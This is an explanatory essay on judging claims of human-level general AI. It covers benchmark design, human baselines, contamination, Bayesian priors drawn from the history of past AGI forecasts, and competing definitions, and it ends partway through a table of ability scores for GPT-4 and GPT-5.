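# How to judge claims of human-level general AI and of progress toward it

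## What is being claimed when someone announces general AI or progress toward it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks, including reasoning, learning, planning, using language and dealing with other people. Engineers have built most AI systems to do only one job, such as playing chess or sorting mail. The term "AGI" refers to the older and larger ambition of building a machine that can do, or learn to do, almost anything a person can do with their mind. Researchers disagree about which people such a machine has to match, on which tasks, and how closely.

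In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind a leading test of progress toward AGI, credited the same model with "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

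ARC Prize's position is perfectly coherent. It accepted one claim about Astra and withheld another, and the two need different evidence.

### Three claims that share a headline

An announcement about AGI can contain any of three claims. The *arrival claim* is that a particular system has human-level general intelligence now. The *progress claim* is that a particular result brings AGI nearer, which presupposes some view of what earlier systems lacked. The *engineering claim* is that known methods will reach the goal, and that the people doing the work can predict its cost and duration within a stated margin of error.

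Suppose a company builds a bookkeeping program and announces that it has achieved AGI. Given a week of any small firm's records, the program keeps that firm's books from then on. In a trial at forty firms, it makes no more mistakes than trained bookkeepers do.

The trial is good evidence that the program can keep books. It is very little evidence for the arrival claim, because the program hasn't been tested on tasks like teaching a child fractions or working out why a colleague has stopped answering messages. It might support a progress claim, depending on how the program gets its results. If the program can work out an unfamiliar filing system from a handful of examples, and could do the same with a hospital's staff rota, it has an ability that a general system would need, and that is progress if earlier programs lacked it. But if the company's staff wrote the rules of accounting into it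 by hand, the company has a good product and has not brought AGI any closer. Neither finding would do much to support the engineering claim. The company would also have to show that it knows how to extend the program from bookkeeping to everything else, for instance by showing that its forecasts of the cost and accuracy of earlier extensions to payroll and tax were close.

It can also be true that progress has been made without it being true that only engineering remains, or the other way around. A bridge that nobody has started can be a matter of engineering, because engineers know how to build bridges and can estimate the cost. In research, the next step after a real advance may still depend on a discovery that nobody knows how to make.

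Someone can forecast that AGI will arrive soon without claiming to know how to build it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Yet in an April interview he named continuous learning (continuing to learn from new experience after training ends), memory and reasoning as problems researchers still have to solve. These statements are consistent, because a person can expect several discoveries to come soon and may have good reasons for it. But those reasons differ in kind from a builder's reasons for expecting to finish by a certain date.

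### General, human-level, robust

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do or learn. It is separate from how well the system does any one of them. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), which were general even though they could barely put a paragraph together.

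A calculator can be very good at arithmetic and do nothing else because its designers worked out the procedure and built it into the device, which never has to find a method for itself. In people, abilities are more closely linked. Psychologists have long observed that those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to a common factor called *g*, although others dispute that it exists. Nobody can assume the same pattern in machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American for its article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine with a given exam score may be unable to do what a person with that score could do. The bar exam is a reasonable test of law graduates partly because they already have other abilities the job requires, such as understanding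 social situations, remembering recent events and finding their way to court.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a serious argument that training on one task can be enough to produce general AI. He told Musser that predicting the next word of a text is a single task but a special one, because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. He thinks that language opens the way to everything else, and that AGI arrived with the language models of some years ago. He concedes that humans don't work this way, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unconvinced. He says a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet before it could reason. Agüera y Arcas seems right that training on one task need not produce a narrow system, but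 how broad the resulting system is still has to be measured.

No system will be completely general. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, says in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so generality comes in degrees. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. She points out that some abilities trade off against each other: young children learn quickly and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor at long-term planning. Even if she is mostly right, it is still useful to ask whether a machine's range of abilities is as wide as a person's.

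"Human-level" means as good as people, which has no content until someone specifies which people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tasks to a system and a large sample of adults, then working out what share of the adults the system beats in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. The framework keeps the ten results separate because an average can hide a serious weakness. A system that beats 99% of adults in nine faculties but only 5% in memory would average about 90%, yet it might be unable to use what someone taught it the day before. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged", and computers have long had one. Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, is the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy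 for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as folding laundry, are often hard for machines.

A system is robust if its performance holds up when someone repeats the task, rewords it, alters it, makes it longer or tries to break the system. NIST, the American standards institute, uses an international definition, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The simplest check is to run the same task again. Burnell and colleagues warn that today's systems are partly random and can produce wildly different results on an identical task, especially if it has many steps. NIST treats robustness and "generalizability" as a single property, but for judging AGI claims it helps to separate robustness from breadth, because a calculator is extremely robust despite being narrow, while a chatbot that can attempt almost anything may still fail one time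 in four for no visible reason.

### What a test score is made of

Most evidence for AGI claims comes from benchmark scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. Players score higher the fewer actions they need to work out and finish each game.

"Few" is judged against a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public, not selected for puzzle skill. Its baseline for each level of a game was the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. This excludes players who gave up, so the bar is somewhat higher than "the typical person". The choice of human figure makes a large difference. ARC Prize says that humans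 can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI, working from the official gameplay logs, estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. Both figures can be right, since the first is about which games people can solve and the second is about how efficiently individual players got through them. A headline that compares a machine's score with "100% for humans" uses the figure more favorable to humans.

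The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. OpenAI's estimate of the human score comes from *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company also reported there that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because a player who forgets their plan after each move will play badly. ARC Prize chose its harness to compare every company's models on the same minimal terms.

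Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is rather like concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. When OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software faults, it found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The faults came from public code that many AI developers use for training. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems that had appeared in their training data, so a rising score partly measured exposure to the answers. The usual defence is not to publish test items, which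 works only while they stay private.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could let a country automate its entire arms production, and that two evenly matched rivals with such factories would each feel pressure to start building first. His definition fit his interest in what happens when people are no longer needed. Burnell and colleagues quote him as meaning systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of an operation.

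Gubrud's phrase did not spread, and others came up with it again a few years later. By Goertzel's account, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that everyone else's work was weak, and philosophers used it for John Searle's different question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers the book as being from 2005. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

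The new name caught on because some researchers felt, after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Goertzel told Musser that if you spoke of building thinking machines in those years, "people thought you were a nutcase". But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the label divided researchers into those doing work that mattered and those supposedly wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field.

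The 2007 book emphasized learning. An AGI would solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones that it had not known about when it was built. The meaning has since shifted in more than one direction. One popular test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Mitchell says that as robots continued to struggle with handling objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks and kept cognitive ones, then narrowed further to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

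Money also changed the meaning of the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2023 contract with Microsoft instead set the threshold at systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to press reports collected in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. In April 2026 the two firms rewrote their deal so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on technological progress. By September, Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Huang had already announced AGI once that year, in March, after an interviewer proposed testing whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026).

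Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human, or to mean a conscious machine. Goertzel and the other pioneers thought of superintelligence as a stage after AGI. So in 2026, "AGI" may refer to a language model from 2023 or to a machine that nobody has built yet.

### The order of judgement

How much evidence an AGI claim needs depends on how such claims have fared before. It is best to set that standard before looking at the new results, since anyone who has just seen an impressive score will be tempted to choose a standard that the score meets.

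The next step is to state the claim in a form that could turn out false. Such a statement is often missing. The AGI Society examined the September statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Once the claim is fixed, one can choose tests that bear on it, covering breadth, unfamiliar problems and reliability over long stretches of work. The results will rarely all agree, so the next step is to combine them, allowing for overlap between tests that largely measure the same thing.

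Partial results come after that, because whether a new ability counts as progress depends on what complete systems still lack. The engineering claim comes last, because judging it requires knowing which problems remain and how well the people working on them have predicted their own results.

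## How much evidence a claim needs after decades of failed ones

People have expected human-level AI since the 1950s, and it has not come when they expected it. Many people reasonably conclude that any new claim needs strong evidence, but someone who leaves "strong" vague can accept or dismiss almost any result. Probability theory offers a way to quantify how strong the evidence must be.

### Odds before and after a test

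Bayes's rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The *prior* is the probability that the claim is true before taking the evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the revised probability afterward.

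Suppose, using invented figures, that a company announces its system has human-level general intelligence, and an observer gives the claim a 2% chance of being true. The system then passes a hard test. A system with such intelligence would pass with probability 0.95, and one without it with probability 0.30, because there are other ways to get the answers right. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so the odds that the claim is true rise from 1:49 to 3.2:49, a probability of about 6%. The observer should now be about three times as confident in the claim but still think it very probably false.

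Suppose 1,000 systems are announced as AGI and 20 of them really are. A test that recognizes real AGI 95% of the time passes 19 of those 20. If it also passes 30% of the other 980, that adds 294 false positives, so only 19 of the 313 systems that pass, about 6%, have AGI. This share seems wrong to many people because the test recognizes real AGI so reliably.

Passing three independent tests of this kind gives a combined ratio of about 32, which raises the probability to 39%. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a combined ratio of 9 × 49, or 441. Five such tests fall just short, so six are needed. A single test would be enough only if no more than about one in 460 systems without general intelligence could pass it.

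Failing this test is much stronger evidence than passing it. A system with AGI fails 5% of the time and a system without it fails 70% of the time, so one failure divides the odds that the claim is true by 14, which lowers its probability to about 0.15%.

The multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that a system without general intelligence is no more likely to pass one test if it has passed another. Tests often share a weakness, however. Suppose such a system has a 30% chance of passing the first test because the questions resemble its training data, and the other two tests have similar questions. If it passes the first, it might have a 90% chance of passing each of the others. Its chance of passing all three is then 24%, compared with under 3% if the tests were independent. The combined ratio is only about 3.5 and the posterior is 7%, so the second and third tests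 have added less than one percentage point. For the same reason, twenty benchmark scores published by a company may provide little more evidence than a single score.

### Where a prior can come from

The 2% was invented, but there are better ways to choose a number. The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession, which is meant for someone who knows only how often a thing has happened so far. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after n failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is 1/(n + 2). The field of AI conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If every year since then was a failed attempt at AGI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

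In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied this rule and explained why its results are unreliable. It gives the pioneers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected those figures at the time. The results also depend on the unit of time, since counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

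Davidson's remedy was to base the starting probability on experience with comparable projects, so he called his priors "semi-informative". In the version he mostly used, if the chance of success at the first attempt is 1/N, the chance at the next attempt after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose N, Davidson looked at comparisons such as eleven large scientific and engineering successes, which took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures, which have roughly a 1-in-170 chance of being settled in any given year. He thought each comparison was weak. He settled on a 1/N of about 1/300 for a year of AI research and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable.

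In Davidson's model, seventy years of failure lower the annual probability of AGI from 1/300 to 1/370, a fall of less than a fifth. Davidson himself concluded that someone who never thought AGI would be easy should have learned rather little from its failure to appear. A very low probability in his model comes mainly from believing at the outset that developing AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

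Calendar years are also a poor unit for counting failed attempts. They give equal weight to a year in which researchers had slightly more computing power than the year before and a year in which they had ten times more. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as one attempt, so that a year of 10% growth contains about ten attempts and a year of tenfold growth about 230. His central estimate of the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' working years and 15% with computing power, although the last figure is higher partly because he began counting failures later. His overall estimate was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. People dispute whether more computing power brings AGI closer, but anyone who counts in calendar years also takes a side, because that method gives growth in computing power no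 weight.

One critic, responding to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, objected that AGI never had a clear-cut "first trial" and called the resulting prior useless. Davidson admitted that a constant chance per attempt is unrealistic. But he said he had also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in turn, and after a few decades these agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. That seems close enough for a rough starting point, but not for distinguishing 0.3% from 0.5%.

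### This year and this system

All of these figures are for the chance that somebody builds AGI in a given period, but an announcement is about one particular system. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives this year is 1 in 72, and five equally credible companies each announce that they have built it. If at most one of them can be right, each announcement has a prior probability of at most 1 in 360.

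A new claim can also be more credible than the past failures suggest. Companies choose when to make announcements, and a cautious laboratory that makes its first one probably has something to show. AGI may also have arrived in an earlier year without general agreement that it had. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks it came with the language models of some years ago, would reject the count of seventy failures, because it assumes a definition of AGI that no existing system meets.

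The natural prior for a claim comes from the record of similar claims. If 48 earlier announcements of AGI had all been false, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/50 chance of being true, which is the 2% used in the worked example. The number 48 is hypothetical, and people would disagree about which announcements to count. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told an audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". That sounds like an announcement of AGI, but in the same talk he placed machines with the full range of the human mind in the "visible future".

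### What the old forecasts are worth

Simon also predicted in that talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would drive an explosive development of science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994.

Muehlhauser (2016), working for Open Philanthropy, traced many such statements to their sources and found that the optimism was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. It comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, and he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within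 eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and another researcher the reporter had interviewed said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Computer scientists as a group were more careful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied experts' rules to narrow commercial problems. According to Muehlhauser, the false alarms about AGI itself came mainly from some of the field's founders between 1956 and 1973.

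In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, the best-known statistical study of past forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that forecasters most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing, and that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the second finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. The column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, so several people appeared in both groups. Sotala agreed, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

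Armstrong also sorted the forecasts by who made them and found that 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the difference isn't surprising, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. They are also the most likely to announce that it has been achieved.

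There is good reason to expect poor forecasts of AGI because, as Armstrong and Sotala noted, experts do best when they soon find out whether they were right, and someone predicting AGI decades ahead gets no such feedback. The record of forecasts should make people distrust confident dates. The record of earlier tests is more useful for judging whether an existing system qualifies, because the person judging it has a machine to examine, which a forecaster in 1962 did not.

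### Tests that narrower systems passed

A test's *false-positive rate* is the share of systems without general intelligence that pass it. In the worked example it was 30%, and it largely determined the result. Judging from past tests, designers tend to underestimate it.

Some of the first AI researchers believed that the principles behind great chess were the principles behind all intelligent behavior. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without using most of those principles. Beating a world champion was also a strange test of human-level intelligence, because almost no humans can do it. A machine exactly as capable as a typical person at everything would have lost to Kasparov, so a win was probably evidence against human-level intelligence, with a likelihood ratio below one.

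In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the greatest champions of *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show that had looked like a better test because its clues used puns and allusions and covered almost any subject. But Watson's engineers had spent years building it to answer *Jeopardy!* clues, so the win was poor evidence that it could do anything very different.

The Winograd Schema Challenge is the most instructive case, because its designers tried hard to rule out tricks. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2010 as an improvement on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. One question asks what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Examiners choose one version of each pair at random, so a program that ignores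 the changed word is right only half the time. To do much better, a program seemed to need common sense about objects and people.

In the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge contest, no program did much better than chance. The first program to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Another reached 72.5% in May 2019, and by that November a language model tuned on similar problems scored 90.1%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, concluded that solving these puzzles is no substitute for common sense, let alone intelligence. One weakness they identified was in the rule that a program should not be able to find the answer from which words commonly appear together. The rule didn't specify which body of text to check, and it was hard to tell whether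 a given question obeyed it.

In 2016 the test's false-positive rate looked close to zero, since every program lacked common sense and none did well. Anyone who applied that rate to the systems of 2019 would have drawn much too strong a conclusion. A test's false-positive rate depends on which systems take it, and it tends to rise once a prize or a public ranking gives people a reason to work on that specific test.

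Chess, *Jeopardy!* and Winograd schemas are famous partly because narrower systems passed them, so they are not a fair sample of all tests. But they do show that systems without general intelligence can pass a test more often than the 30% assumed in the worked example. If such systems pass 95% of the time, the same rate as systems with general intelligence, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of general intelligence.

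### The case for a higher starting point

Some people think this history is irrelevant. Early researchers mostly wrote their programs' rules by hand, on machines far less powerful than today's. By the estimates Davidson used, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. He also used a figure, which he stressed was speculative, of about 10²⁴ operations for the computation in a human brain over thirty years. Training GPT-3, which he took to be the largest AI system of 2020, required about a third as many. If AGI requires anything like as much computation as a brain does, most of the seventy failures were inevitable and are weak evidence about present attempts.

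That is a good argument, but its effect depends on the prior one starts with. If the count begins in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, there have been 26 failures. Laplace's rule then raises the probability for the next year from 1/72 to 1/28, while Davidson's estimate, which starts at 1/300 before any failures, rises only from 1/370 to 1/326. A much higher prior has to come from evidence that present systems are close to AGI, and his method deliberately leaves out such evidence.

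One possible difference from earlier claims is that general-purpose models have passed recent tests. Deep Blue played chess and Watson answered quiz clues, but today a single model may attempt legal questions, software repairs and the ARC-AGI-3 games. If nobody built or tuned a model for a test, it has fewer ways to pass without the ability the test is meant to measure, so a pass is better evidence. How much better depends on whether its developers trained it on similar questions, which outsiders often can't check.

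Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert, asked in late 2025, predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted in a comment under the article that this meant solving five of fifteen problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. One result on so few problems proves little, but the institute had found that experts also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

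If experts underestimate progress, those who think AGI is remote may also be underestimating how close it is, so this finding makes a higher prior reasonable. But if systems without AGI keep passing tests sooner than experts expect, experts have also been underestimating how often the tests give false positives, and each pass is weaker evidence than they thought. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, still gave 2047 as their median year for AGI, if it comes this century.

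The table uses the test from the worked example and shows how much depends on the prior.

| Prior for the claim | After one pass | After three independent passes | Combined ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 9% | 2,991 |
| 2% | 6% | 39% | 441 |
| 20% | 44% | 89% | 36 |

Two people who agree about every test result can therefore disagree about the claim. Their different priors matter mainly because the tests are weak, so better tests would settle the disagreement where further argument over the scores won't. If only 5% of systems without general intelligence could pass each test, passing three independent tests would give a combined likelihood ratio of 6,859, enough to move even the person who started at 0.3% above 95%.

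### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AGI claims often complain that skeptics move the goalposts, so that whatever a machine does stops counting as intelligence. Sometimes they are right, but a person who thinks less of a test after a machine passes it may simply have learned something about the test. It can be hard for others to tell which has happened.

We learn that a test was weak when we find evidence that a system without general intelligence could pass it, such as copies of the questions in the training data or the system's failure on slightly altered versions. That evidence raises our estimate of the test's false-positive rate, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Moving the goalposts instead means raising the standard when the only new fact is that a machine has met the old one.

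Some doubts about the Winograd test came before machines passed it. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the test's creators, predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding language. Because he wrote this in 2011, his objection can't be dismissed as an excuse invented in 2019. The test's creators are in a weaker position because they had trusted the test and gave it up after machines had passed. Their reasons can convince both skeptics and believers only if both can check them, and the published account of the test's faults lets them do so.

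In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked fellow computer scientists whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence if it passed a test and they knew nothing else about it. That is the right question to ask before a test. A fuller answer than yes or no would state the pass mark, estimate how often a system without general intelligence would reach it, and list the discoveries that would invalidate a pass. Someone who writes down a 2% prior probability that the system has general intelligence, and a 30% false-positive rate for the test, is committed to a probability of about 6% after a pass. They cannot honestly say afterwards that the result proves everything or nothing. The commitment also constrains believers, including companies that might otherwise choose an easier definition of AGI once they know what their system can do.

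No list will cover every weakness. If an unforeseen one is found after a system passes, the pass should count for less, but it should not count as a failure. If the flaw is bad enough to make the result worthless, the likelihood ratio goes back to 1 and the observer returns to the prior. The examiners can then repair the test and run it again on questions no one has seen. They can draw these from a reserve like the sixty additional Winograd schemas that Davis wrote in 2015 and never published.

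## Choosing a definition and measuring breadth of ability

The statement "this system has AGI" needs a definite meaning before anyone can assign it a probability. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the statement is undefined, and so neither true nor false, unless the claimant specifies which tasks it covers, how often each kind of task comes up, how performance is measured, and what resources the system may use, such as computing time, memory and outside tools.

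### What to fix before testing

Suppose a company says its program can do an office administrator's work and sets the pass mark at 90% of tasks. The program completes 97% of written tasks but can't handle phone calls. It scores 92% and passes if phone calls make up 5% of the test, but scores 82% and fails if they make up 15%. Either mix might be realistic for some office, so the company should choose one before it sees any results. Majumdar proves more generally that if a system's performance collapses on some tasks, an arbitrarily small change in the mix can disqualify it. With an average score, this happens only to a system already very close to the pass mark, but that is also when a company is most likely to make an announcement.

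The choice of which people to compare an AI with matters just as much. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the median adult, the well-educated adult and the specialist are different standards, and that popular claims tend not to specify which one they mean. Majumdar objects that human performance can't define general intelligence at all, because people are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at many others, such as long calculations. That is a fair point about intelligence in the abstract, but most AGI claims compare a system with a particular group of people, and such a comparison can still be precise.

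Tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures its searching rather than its memory, so examiners should at least give the human participants the same tools. Banning tools also has a drawback. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares it to testing a literate person's intelligence after taking away their pen. Time limits matter for a similar reason, since a system that needs six hours to book a flight has the ability in some sense, but few people would want to use it.

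### What the main definitions measure

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to earn reward across all computable environments, meaning every setting that a computer program could simulate. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

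Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, mainly because there is no general way to compute K(μ). The sum also has infinitely many terms, but this is a smaller problem because the weights shrink quickly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Researchers can approximate the number by sampling environments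 and using a cruder measure of simplicity, but the result then depends on their choices, including the programming language in which they measure length.

In practice, the formula also gives the ability to run a school almost no weight compared with the ability to play very simple games, because simulating a school would take an enormous program. It doesn't include a human reference point, so we can't use it to determine which score would be human-level. It is still useful as an exact statement of the idea, shared by most later definitions, that intelligence shows itself across many settings.

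In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a more practical scheme, *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system's depth of performance separately from its breadth. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The researchers rated the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI and thought no system had reached Competent AGI, the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Krakauer instead describes the scheme as rating those chatbots "Competent" narrow AI. Both descriptions have some basis, because the researchers considered the best language models competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, but only emerging across the whole range. They described what tests for the scheme should be like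 but left building them for later.

Other definitions are based on economic work. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an "employment test", under which machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the share of those jobs machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard of performance, since systems have to outperform people, but it requires this only for "most economically valuable work".

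These economic definitions are attractive because many people care about AGI mainly for its effect on jobs. But a job can disappear without any machine matching the worker's mind. Push-button controls, for example, replaced elevator operators. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

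Answers about economic milestones are also very sensitive to wording. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047, but didn't give an even chance of full automation of labor until 2116. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from what people imagine when they hear "task" or "labor".

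François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills for tasks that its makers did not prepare it for.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and his 32 coauthors, who include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the prominent skeptic Gary Marcus, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They turn this definition into a score using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities. Psychologists developed the model by applying factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores tend to rise and fall together, to more than a century of test results. The model places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and stored knowledge in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests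 given individually now follow it, at least implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points. They divided those points among narrower abilities and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. Reasoning about new problems, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for finding the rule behind a pattern, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test resembles the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, losing 2 for patterns and 1 for adaptation.

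| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
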